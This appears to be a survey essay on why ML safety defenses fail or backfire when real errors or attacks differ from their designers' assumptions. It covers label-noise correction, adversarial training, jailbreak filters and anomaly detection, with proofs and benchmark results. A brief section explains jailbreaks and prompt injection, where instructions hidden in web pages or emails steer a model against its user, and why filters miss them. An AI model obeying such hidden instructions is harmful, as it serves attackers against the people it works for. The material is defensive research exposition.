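# Safety defenses that overfit to the error model their designers assumed

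## What a defense assumes about errors and attacks

Machine learning models learn from data that contain mistakes, and in use they receive inputs their designers didn't plan for, some from people trying to make them fail. A defense is a method for limiting the damage, such as correcting the training data, hardening the model, or screening its inputs and outputs. Its designers have to make assumptions about the errors and attacks it will face, and those assumptions can be wrong. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that DivideMix, a method for training on partly mislabeled images, did better than ordinary training on tissue slides with randomly flipped labels but worse on eye photographs that community healthcare workers had mislabeled. The two tests also used different images, so the type of labeling error may not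 explain the whole reversal.

The *error model* is the designers' assumption about which errors or attacks will occur, and in what proportions. For attacks, it is usually called a *threat model*. A *realistic shift* is a change from the assumed errors or data to those that occur in use, such as from random flips to the healthcare workers' mistakes.

A defense *fails* when it protects much less than its original evaluation reported. It *backfires* when the defended system does worse, on a stated measure, than the same system without the defense. Suppose a defense scored 90% in its original test and scores 60% in a clinic. It has failed, but it is still worth using if ordinary training would score 50% there. If ordinary training would score 70%, the defense has backfired and the clinic should drop it. A study that compares defenses only with one another can detect failures but not backfires.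 Detecting a backfire requires an *undefended baseline*, meaning the same model trained or run in the ordinary way and tested on the same inputs.

### Label-noise correction

Label-noise correction aims to train an accurate classifier on data in which some labels are wrong. Such data are common because expert labeling is expensive. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that researchers often rely on non-expert crowd workers instead, or search for images by keyword and use the keyword as the label.

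Many correction methods describe the mistakes with a *transition matrix* T, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Its entries are

T_ij = P(recorded label is j | true label is i),

so each row adds up to 1. Under *symmetric noise*, every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. With ten classes and ε = 20%, a truck keeps its label with probability 0.8 and turns into each of the other nine classes with probability of about 0.022. Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Trucks may then often become automobiles and hardly ever frogs, but every truck runs the same risk. *Instance-dependent noise* drops that restriction. The table becomes T(x), which can differ for each image x, so a blurry truck can run a higher risk than a sharp one. Chen, Ye and colleagues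 (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, give the example of a handwritten 8 whose shape invites the label 6.

If the designer knows T, they can use the "forward" correction of Patrini and colleagues, which passes the network's prediction through T before scoring it. For example, if the two classes are healthy and ill, with 20% symmetric noise, and the network puts the chance of illness at 90%, the recorded label should be "ill" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Training compares that 74% with the recorded label, so it no longer pushes the network to reproduce the errors. Patrini and colleagues proved that, when T is known and invertible, the same model minimizes the corrected loss on noisy labels and the original loss on clean labels. They also called class-conditional noise an approximation, useful in cases such as dog breeds that non-experts can't tell apart.

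Other methods don't use T and rely instead on the *small-loss rule*, which treats the examples a network fits most easily as correctly labeled. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss (the penalty for disagreeing with the recorded label) is smallest, and the other network learns from those. The reasoning is that networks learn simple, general patterns early in training and memorize the exceptions later, so a label that is hard to fit early on is probably wrong. DivideMix also separates its training examples by their loss.

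The rule of treating easily fitted labels as correct works as long as wrong labels look like exceptions. But when annotators make the same mistake on similar images, the mistakes form a pattern. Chen and colleagues found that networks fit such instance-dependent errors more easily than the same share of symmetric errors, which are spread randomly and evenly across classes. The rule is therefore more likely to accept instance-dependent errors as correct labels.

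Researchers assume the simpler kinds of noise mostly because anyone can generate them. Han and colleagues started with three clean image collections and corrupted the labels using matrices they chose. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, say this noise remains the standard test because it is simple and easy to generate, even though it does not model realistic errors. A lack of suitable datasets had also limited controlled studies to artificial noise, according to *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019).

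Human mistakes do look different, because they depend on the individual image and not only on its class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion indirectly, using Clothing1M, a set of about a million shopping-site photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. If the errors depended only on the class, no network could predict which particular photographs were mislabeled, and its error rate on held-out noisy labels should not fall appreciably below 38%. Their network's error rate was 16%, so it must have learned part of the error pattern from the images. The 38% figure relies on a transition matrix estimated from a hand-checked subset, but imprecision in that estimate could hardly explain a gap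 of 22 points.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for inputs that an attacker has altered to make it err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximization represents the attacker, searching the set S of permitted alterations for the most damaging one. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that alteration.

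The error model is defined entirely by S, which is usually an *Lp ball*, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, where p specifies how distance is measured. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity radius of 8 on CIFAR-10, where color values run from 0 to 255. A value of 120 may move anywhere between 112 and 128, and all 3,072 values in the image may move at once. An L1 ball limits the sum of the changes, and an L2 ball limits the square root of the sum of their squares, so an L2 ball of radius 8 would let one value change by 8 only if no other value changed. Sliding the whole photograph one pixel to the left can change many values by far more than 8, which puts it outside the L-infinity ball even though a person would scarcely notice the shift.

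During training, the algorithm starts from a random point in the ball and takes several small steps that each raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever a step leaves the ball. It then updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label. For CIFAR-10, the search took seven steps.

This setup is attractive because, if the loss stays small for every alteration in S, no attack within S can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice the guarantee doesn't fully hold, since the search only approximates the worst alteration and the network only partly resists it. The CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack in the study. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The defense therefore backfires on unaltered images, but a user who fears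 attacks may gladly accept the lower accuracy, so the measure needs to be stated in any claim that a defense backfires.

The guarantee does not cover alterations outside S. Mądry and colleagues meant S to capture images that look alike, and they called broader notions of similarity an important direction for research. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, object that real attackers do not confine themselves to Lp balls. They tried six other attacks on adversarially trained networks and on an ordinarily trained one. Networks trained against L-infinity changes resisted the unfamiliar attacks much less well than the familiar one. On average they still did better than the ordinary network, so in the terms above the defense failed but did not backfire.

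### Jailbreak filters

A *jailbreak* is one or more prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers have trained it to refuse. A *jailbreak filter*, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a classifier meant to detect jailbreaks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these filters, describes three things a filter can check: the user's prompt, the model's internal state while it processes the prompt, and the finished answer. If the filter flags a jailbreak, the user gets a standard refusal.

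Filters on the prompt or the answer are mostly text classifiers, and many are language models. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A probe adds little computation because the model computes those numbers anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

In a jailbreak, the user wants forbidden content, whereas in a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model serve the attacker. The hidden instruction may look harmless, such as an instruction to forward a message, so there is little reason to expect a filter trained to recognize requests for bomb recipes to catch it.

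The designers of a filter assume that future attacks will resemble the ones they know. Early filters measured how improbable a prompt's wording was, because one well-known attack appends strings of gibberish. As Wang and colleagues note, such filters work only against attacks with unreadable text, and other methods already generate jailbreaks in fluent prose. A trained classifier depends on the same assumption, though less obviously. It learns from a collection of known jailbreaks and harmless prompts. This approach takes few resources and leaves the language model unchanged, but designers often test the classifier on prompts held back from the same collection, so the test prompts share their origins with the training prompts.

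An attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model complies. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot increase the number of successful attacks, so any harm it does will show up mainly in the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

### Anomaly detectors

An *anomaly detector* looks for abnormal inputs, such as a cracked part on a production line or a fraudulent payment. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* uses this approach to protect a classifier from inputs unlike its training data, such as a scan showing a disease absent from the training scans. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that anomaly detectors usually learn only from normal examples, while OOD detection starts from labeled categories and looks for inputs outside them.

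The detector scores each input for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms, so researchers often report the *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score anomalies as less unusual than normal inputs.

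A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If it inspects 100,000 good parts and 100 cracked ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every crack even if it catches them all. If dimmer factory lighting then raises the scores of good and cracked parts by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but far more good parts cross the old threshold.

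The designers assume that normal inputs will keep looking like the training data and that real anomalies will resemble the ones in the test. Both assumptions are hard to avoid, since anomalies are rare and nobody can collect examples of ones they haven't foreseen. Designers instead use substitutes, such as images from another dataset, or create their own. Lu and colleagues describe several methods that generate artificial outliers from sparsely populated regions of the normal data.

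### Accidental and deliberate shifts

In some realistic shifts, nature or human fallibility produces different errors. Errors from a tired annotator or a new camera do not change in response to the defense, so a representative sample of them gives a fair estimate of how well the defense will work, at least until conditions change again.

In some settings, an opponent chooses the errors. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A defense's average performance against past attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who can search for its weakest point, so researchers also test defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. In the same team's weather experiments, snowflakes placed at random on a photograph barely affected classifiers,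 but when an algorithm optimized the snow to cause errors, light snow did more damage than heavy random snow.

Label-noise correction and anomaly detection mostly deal with accidental shifts, while adversarial training and jailbreak filters mostly deal with deliberate ones. But people can also mislabel data on purpose, and fraudsters and network intruders try to evade anomaly detectors.

### The case for simple error models

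Researchers have practical reasons for making these assumptions. If they flip labels at random, they can set the error rate to 20% or 50% and keep everything else the same, which lets them measure the effect of the error rate. They also know every correct answer, which is rarely possible with real data. Wei and colleagues note that most images in three large web-collected datasets have no verified label to check against, so nobody knows exactly how many of the labels are wrong.

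Simple error models also make proofs possible, because they give researchers an exact statement to prove. The result of Patrini and colleagues depends on one fixed matrix T that describes the errors in every image, and the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues sought depends on a precisely defined S. Each theorem holds only under its assumption, and proving the theorem doesn't show whether an actual set of labels or an actual attacker meets that assumption.

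## Proofs about defenses built on the wrong assumption

A defense can do harm even when its designer's math is correct and the assumed overall error rate is exactly right. The simplest proof comes from label-noise correction and needs only arithmetic.

### Correcting for the wrong label noise

Take two equally common classes, 0 and 1. The designer believes that annotators record 40% of class 1 as class 0 and never make the opposite mistake, so that 20% of all labels are wrong. Let p be the true probability that a given input belongs to class 1, and q the probability that its recorded label is 1. Under the designer's assumption q = 0.6p. A network trained on the recorded labels learns q, and the designer recovers p by dividing:

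p = q / 0.6

Now suppose that 20% of the labels are indeed wrong, but that the noise is symmetric. Then

q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

For an input with p = 0.3, the best prediction is class 0, which is right 70% of the time. Here q = 0.38, which is below one half, so the uncorrected network predicts class 0. The correction turns 0.38 into 0.63, so the corrected network predicts class 1, which is right only 30% of the time.

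Putting the true q into the designer's formula gives (0.2 + 0.6p)/0.6 = p + 1/3. The correction therefore adds a third to every probability, up to the maximum of 1. This raises the estimate above one half whenever p is above 0.167, so the prediction is wrong for every input with p between 0.167 and 0.5. The correction doesn't improve any prediction, because under symmetric noise q is above one half exactly when p is, so the uncorrected network already makes the best prediction for every input.

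The added error depends on how many inputs fall in the harmful range. If every p is close to 0 or 1, no prediction changes. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the uncorrected network errs on 25% of inputs, the lowest rate possible, and the corrected one errs on about 36%. If the designer had been right about the noise, the correction would have lowered the error rate from about 36% to 25%, the same amount by which it raises the rate here.

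The theorem of Patrini and colleagues requires the true transition matrix, so none of this contradicts it. A designer who knew that the classes were balanced could have caught the mistake by counting labels. The assumed noise would leave 30% of the recorded labels in class 1, while symmetric noise leaves 50%. Counting is less useful with more classes, because a matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries and the label counts supply only nine independent numbers.

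### Two attacks that no classifier resists together

A better estimate of the noise would have fixed the label correction. But in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a setting where no training method can make a model resist both of two attacks, no matter what its designers know.

In this setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. If d is 10,000 and α is 2, then η is 0.02. A single weak feature then predicts y barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features predicts y correctly about 98% of the time.

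An L-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04 in this example. That is enough to make all the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, but far too little to flip the strong feature, which needs a change of 2. An L1 attacker, whose changes may add up to 2, can flip the strong feature but can't shift all the weak ones, which would take a total change of 400.

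Tramèr and Boneh then consider inputs whose strong feature follows the pattern of class +1 while their weak features follow that of class −1. The L-infinity attacker produces such inputs from examples of class +1, and the L1 attacker produces them from examples of class −1. The two batches are statistically identical, so any classifier labels the same share of each as +1. Call this share a. Let b be the share that the classifier labels as +1 among inputs with the reverse mixture, a strong feature from class −1 and weak features from class +1. The classifier's accuracies are then

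under the L-infinity attack: (1 + a − b)/2
under the L1 attack: (1 + b − a)/2

and they add up to 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, with p₀ at 95%, gets 95% under the L-infinity attack and 5% under the L1 attack. No classifier can average better than 50%, which is what it would get by ignoring the input and always answering +1.

The sum is also 1 for an ordinarily trained classifier. Any defense that gains ten points of accuracy against one of the two attacks therefore loses ten points against the other, compared with that undefended baseline. This exact tradeoff holds for the two attacks in the proof. A stronger attack within the same limits could lower both accuracies, with or without the defense.

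Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between robustness to L-infinity changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image. They model a rotation or shift as moving the strong feature to one of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction already give 49 positions.

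The conflict depends on how much each attacker may change. If the L1 attacker's total change were limited to less than 1, the strong feature would keep its sign under both attacks, and a classifier using it alone would resist both. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They still take the result seriously because current networks may learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features, and they found similar trade-offs in experiments on images.

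### When robustness carries over to a larger threat model

The two attacks above are nearly opposites. A designer might hope a defense would hold up better when the real attacker can do everything the designer planned for and somewhat more. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies this case. The source threat model, S, is the set of alterations used in training, and the target threat model, T, is the set available to the real attacker. If the attacker has only some of the options in S, the worst-case loss can't rise. If T is larger than S, the designer needs a limit on the gap L_T − L_S, the difference between the average worst-case losses under the two.

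Their limit treats the network as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a final classifier that turns those numbers into a prediction. The quantity that controls the gap is the *variation* of the features:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

This is the greatest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images. Dai and colleagues proved that

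L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. An attacker who can hardly move the features can hardly raise the loss.

A designer who doesn't know T can measure V(h, S) but not V(h, T). Dai and colleagues relate the two with an *expansion function* s. For every network under consideration, V(h, T) is at most s(V(h, S)), which falls to zero as V(h, S) does. If such a function exists, reducing the variation on known attacks also lowers the upper limit on variation for unknown ones.

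Whether an expansion function exists depends on the network and on both threat models. With linear features, enlarging an L-infinity ball from radius 8 to radius 12 multiplies the variation by exactly 1.5. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function also exists when the attacker adds a different Lp ball, provided the features aren't vastly more sensitive to some directions of change than to others. If the designer planned for no alterations, V(h, S) is zero for every network, so it gives no information about the variation under attack. Deep networks have no general guarantee, because their features can stay flat throughout the training ball and change abruptly just outside it. A designer who relies on an expansion function for a deep network therefore replaces an assumption about the attack with one about how the features behave under unspecified attacks.

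Dai and colleagues tried the idea by adding a penalty on source variation to ordinary adversarial training. Without the penalty, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8 classified 47.5% of images correctly under that attack, but only 2.5% when the attacker could also choose larger changes, spatial distortions or recoloring. The penalty raised the 2.5% to 12.6%, which left most of the gap, and slightly improved accuracy against the original attack. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

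### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training searches for damaging alterations and may miss the worst one. A *robustness certificate* avoids this problem because it is a proof, for one trained network and one input x, that the network gives the same prediction for every x′ within a fixed distance ε of x. Certification methods usually compute limits that the network's outputs can't exceed for any such x′.

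*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses a certified network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The network's certified accuracy is 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test images, the network predicts the recorded digit no matter how an attacker alters the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Future attack methods can't overturn this result, because it covers every image within that limit.

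Like the guarantee sought by adversarial training, a certificate covers only inputs inside the ball. Two networks could make identical predictions inside every certified ball, and so have identical certificates, while only one correctly classifies a slightly shifted digit. Calculating the certificates more carefully wouldn't distinguish the networks.

The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same inside the ball. It guarantees a correct prediction only if the true class also stays the same throughout the ball, which no calculation on the network can establish.

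### When a robust model ignores a real change

A classifier should ignore changes that leave the class alone and respond to those that alter it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that ordinary networks already ignore too much. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only a few of those numbers determine the predicted class. The team combined the class numbers of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search on a conventional network produced similar images. Jacobsen and colleagues partly attributed this to the standard training loss, which a network can minimize by using just enough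 evidence to predict the label and ignoring the rest.

These networks had no defense, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that training against Lp changes makes the problem worse, because Lp distance poorly measures whether an image's meaning has changed. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed a photograph by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that resists every change of that size must still predict "goldfinch" for the pineapple, but a network trained only for smaller changes may misclassify the goldfinch photograph when the noise is added.

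The general argument uses ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If the training radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball of that radius around x contains an image of a different class, and a perfectly robust network will misclassify that image. If the radius is smaller, some harmless changes usually lie outside the ball. A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as the original classification task. If a distance always placed members of the same class closer together than members of different classes, anyone could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labeled example.

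They tested the argument on MNIST by making small changes intended to turn one digit into another, and 40 people judged the results. At a radius of 0.4, an automated method changed the digit that people saw in 37 of 100 images, and changes made by hand succeeded in 88% of 50 images. The network with the 87% certificate agreed with the human judges on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. Its certificate was still mathematically correct, because it guaranteed that the network's prediction would stay constant, and the prediction did.

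Tramèr and colleagues also tested an undefended baseline. At a radius of 0.3, the automated method changed the perceived digit in 21 of 100 images. On those 21, the undefended network agreed with the human judges 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at the same radius never agreed with them. The defense therefore made performance worse on these images, even though they were inside the ball its designers chose. Because the 21 images were selected for a change in the perceived digit, they can't show how often users would encounter the problem.

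Such a network can do well on ordinary test images because standard datasets contain shortcuts, which are robust and predictive features that have little to do with the class. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and L-infinity changes of 0.4 hardly affect this feature. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits weakened such shortcuts, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

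MNIST is unusual in allowing strong robustness at such large radii. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of only 8. Changes of about 25 reliably fool people, according to earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues. Some later defenses are designed for a radius of 32, which is large enough to turn one class into another, so the conflict could become more serious as adversarial training improves.

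### What an anomaly detector can learn from normal data

Designers of anomaly detectors face a more basic difficulty, because the training data usually contain none of the inputs the detector must catch. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when an algorithm can overcome this. They consider a family of possible situations, each with its own normal inputs and anomalies. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection *learnable* over that family if some algorithm, given only normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the data grow. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the family.

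Anomaly detection is not learnable without restrictions on the anomalies, and letting them overlap with normal inputs is enough to make it unlearnable. Suppose a dimly lit good part and a cracked part can produce the same scan. In a factory where 1% of such scans come from cracked parts, a detector that minimizes its error rate should accept them, but in a factory where 90% do, it should flag them. The training set of good parts is identical in both factories, so no algorithm can infer from it which rule to use.

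Removing the overlap doesn't generally solve the problem. Any finite training sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be an anomaly or a normal input that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable for broad classes of models, including standard fully connected neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to the AUROC, so switching to this measure, which ignores how common anomalies are, doesn't avoid those results.

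Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can succeed. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single detector that is nearly the best both on the normal inputs and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany them. The designer must therefore limit the possible anomalies in advance. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm.

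Detectors often do well on benchmarks, so these results might seem too pessimistic. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed differ from one situation to another. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between normal inputs and anomalies does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Detection becomes learnable if every anomaly lies more than some known distance τ from all normal inputs. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and it flags fewer normal inputs as the training set grows.

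The distance τ is itself an error model. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such convenient properties. A benchmark whose anomalies come from an unrelated set of photographs probably has a wide gap between normal and anomalous images. A hairline crack in an otherwise normal part may lie much closer than τ to the normal data, and the same detector would then accept it.

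### Systems tuned to expected shocks

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, describes a similar pattern outside machine learning. The title is their name for systems that design or evolution has made robust to the shocks they were built for but extremely sensitive to others. Their model is a forest on a square grid. Sparks fall mostly near one corner, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer arranges trees and empty firebreaks to keep as many trees as possible after a fire. The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, more than 90% of the sites still held trees after an average fire.

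If sparks begin to fall evenly instead, they often land in the large stands. For a forest tuned to a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, the chance of a fire of a given size then rises in proportion to that size. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let a fire through. A randomly planted forest is not sensitive to where the sparks fall, but it loses most of its trees at high density. The tuned forest may therefore still be better than no design at all, even if it fails under the new sparks. Carlson and Doyle propose planting somewhat fewer trees than the calculated optimum, which lowers the yield but leaves a margin against surprises.

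They stress that the model doesn't represent any specific system, and it proves nothing about neural networks. But it does suggest why careful optimization can increase fragility. Protection uses resources, so an optimizer removes it wherever the error model treats errors as unlikely.

### From possibility to frequency

A proof can show that a conflict must exist wherever its premises hold, so neither more data nor better training will remove it. How often real systems meet those premises is an empirical question. For the label correction, the answer depends on how annotators err and how many inputs have a p between 0.167 and 0.5. For the two attacks, it depends on whether the features of real images divide into strong and weak ones as they do in the theorem. For anomaly detection, it depends on how far real anomalies lie from normal data.

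## Experiments that replace artificial label errors with human ones

### The same product titles with random and real errors

A good test of an error model changes the errors and keeps everything else the same. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) came close to this with 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Each title belongs in one of 5,692 categories, and 15% of the products were listed in the wrong one. Customer complaints and checks by Allegro's staff had exposed these mistakes, so the researchers knew both the original label and the correct one. They trained a text classifier on the original labels. Then they artificially corrupted 15% of the correct labels and trained the classifier again on the same titles.

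With no wrong labels, the classifier got 74.85% of test titles right. Symmetric (random) errors lowered this by about 3 points, to 71.97%, and real errors at the same rate lowered it by about 11 points, to 63.71%.

The team also tested nine correction methods and created several kinds of class-conditional error. "Neighbor" errors move a product to the next category in the same branch of the catalog, such as from summer tires to winter tires. "Confusion" errors move it to a category that the ordinary classifier tends to mix up with the right one. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training and how many points five of the methods gained or lost against it.

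| Method | Symmetric | Neighbor | Confusion | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.97% | 71.77% | 70.75% | 63.71% |
| ELR | +0.18 | +1.30 | +1.27 | +0.01 |
| GJSD | +1.31 | −0.37 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| PRL | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.37 | −2.05 |
| SPL | +0.59 | −4.20 | −5.17 | −4.61 |
| Co-teaching+ | −2.59 | −3.10 | −2.02 | −2.65 |

ELR, which mixes the network's own earlier predictions into its training targets, was the best method on class-conditional errors but did not help with real ones. GJSD, a modified loss function, helped only with symmetric errors. Neither method did noticeable harm where it didn't help.

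PRL, which drops the examples that would change the network's weights the most, backfired most clearly. It barely changed accuracy under any of the artificial errors but lowered it by 2 points under real ones. SPL, which drops the examples with the highest loss, would have looked useful to a designer who tested only symmetric errors, but the class-conditional tests would have shown its weakness. Co-teaching+, a variant of Co-teaching, lowered accuracy in every column.

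Most of the damage from real errors came from the kinds of products that people often misfile. On misfiled products that the team kept out of training, classifiers trained on the original labels repeated the mistake up to 70% of the time, while classifiers trained on symmetric errors almost never reproduced the artificial label. Since misfiled products make up 15% of the data, repeating 70% of the mistakes would lower accuracy by about ten points, which is nearly the whole loss.

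Filing one electric toothbrush under winter tires hardly affects how a classifier labels the next toothbrush. But sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots and all-season tires as summer tires, and a classifier learns these repeated errors just as it learns correct labels. The small-loss rule, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, then keeps many of these wrong labels. SPL drops 15% of each batch, which matches the share of wrong labels, so on average it discards one correct label for every wrong one it keeps. This can hurt small categories, some of which have only five titles.

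Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Rączkowska and colleagues tuned the methods on these titles under both real and symmetric errors. Machine translation from Polish did not create the problem either, since real errors lowered accuracy by about 11 points in both languages. The correctly filed products came from Allegro's most popular items, so the misfiled ones may be harder to classify, which could exaggerate the gap between 71.97% and 63.71%. Harder products would not explain why PRL and SPL did worse than ordinary training on the same labels.

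### Medical images with clinical labels

The medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues covers more methods and kinds of image, but with less control over other differences. They compared ten correction methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, four of which had artificial errors. In the fifth, community healthcare workers had graded eye photographs for damage from diabetes, and experts later supplied the correct grades. The sixth was a larger set of eye photographs that ophthalmologists had regraded. The seventh contained chest X-rays that software had labeled from radiology reports, so its errors are only partly human.

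On the last three datasets, ordinary training averaged 49.68% accuracy over the final five rounds. Eight of the ten methods did worse. DivideMix came last with 38.75%, although it had beaten ordinary training by 82% to 57% on tissue slides with 50% artificial instance-dependent errors. The two methods that estimate a transition matrix scored about 44% and 43%. Both assume class-conditional noise, and a wrong matrix can do harm, as in the earlier two-class example.

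Only SCE (54.1%) and CDR (52.2%) did better than ordinary training, and neither discards any examples. SCE limits the influence of any one label by adding a second term to the loss function, and CDR restrains the weights that seem to be fitting errors.

These averages depend on when training stops, because accuracy can peak and then fall as the network memorizes wrong labels. A clinic can set aside some of its imperfect labels as a validation set and keep the version of the network whose predictions match them best. With this method, ordinary training averaged 53.6% on the three datasets, and all ten correction methods scored lower. DivideMix rose to 51.2%, third among the ten, so its last place was partly due to training for too long.

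The same precaution makes correction look less necessary even for random errors. On tissue slides with 50% symmetric errors, ordinary training reached 93% at the point chosen by the validation set, then fell to 52% by the end. DivideMix reached 90% at its own chosen point. Comparing a correction method with a network that has already memorized the errors can therefore greatly exaggerate the method's benefit.

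The benchmark has weaknesses that make its exact rankings unreliable. Ma and colleagues used each method's recommended optimizer and learning rate, which inventors usually choose for everyday photographs. Better settings might have improved some methods' results. The healthcare workers' dataset has only 1,600 training images and 1,100 test images, so chance alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.5 points. DivideMix's deficit there is larger, at 5 to 7 points depending on the stopping rule.

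### How the small-loss rule discards rare classes

Many medical datasets have a few common diagnoses and several rare ones. A network trained on such a dataset sees few examples of the rare diseases, so at first it gives those diagnoses a low probability even when the label is correct.

Suppose a network assigns a 5% probability to the correct label on a rare lesion and a 10% probability to a wrong label on a common mole. The losses are −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, for the lesion and about 2.3 for the mole. A rule that selects examples with small losses will keep the mislabeled mole and may discard the lesion. The network is then not trained on the rare disease, so its loss on the next example of it will also be high.

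Ma and colleagues observed this in about 10,000 skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. They added artificial instance-dependent errors to 20% of the labels, which let them check which labels the methods kept. Co-teaching kept nearly every correctly labeled image of the most common diagnosis. For two rarer diagnoses, it discarded all the correctly labeled images early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. It ended training with an overall accuracy of 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training.

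At 50% errors the order reversed, and Co-teaching led in overall accuracy by 66% to 55%. But it still did worse than ordinary training on most of the individual diagnoses. Its lead came from the most common diagnosis, which dominates overall accuracy. A hospital that looked only at that figure could choose a defense that makes the classifier worse at recognizing most of the diseases it covers.

To check whether imbalance was responsible, the team went back to the tissue slides, where the classes were similar in size and Co-teaching had beaten ordinary training on every class. They removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, and again added 20% label errors. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, but it now did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. The imbalance is the likely cause, since the type of image and the method of generating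 errors stayed the same.

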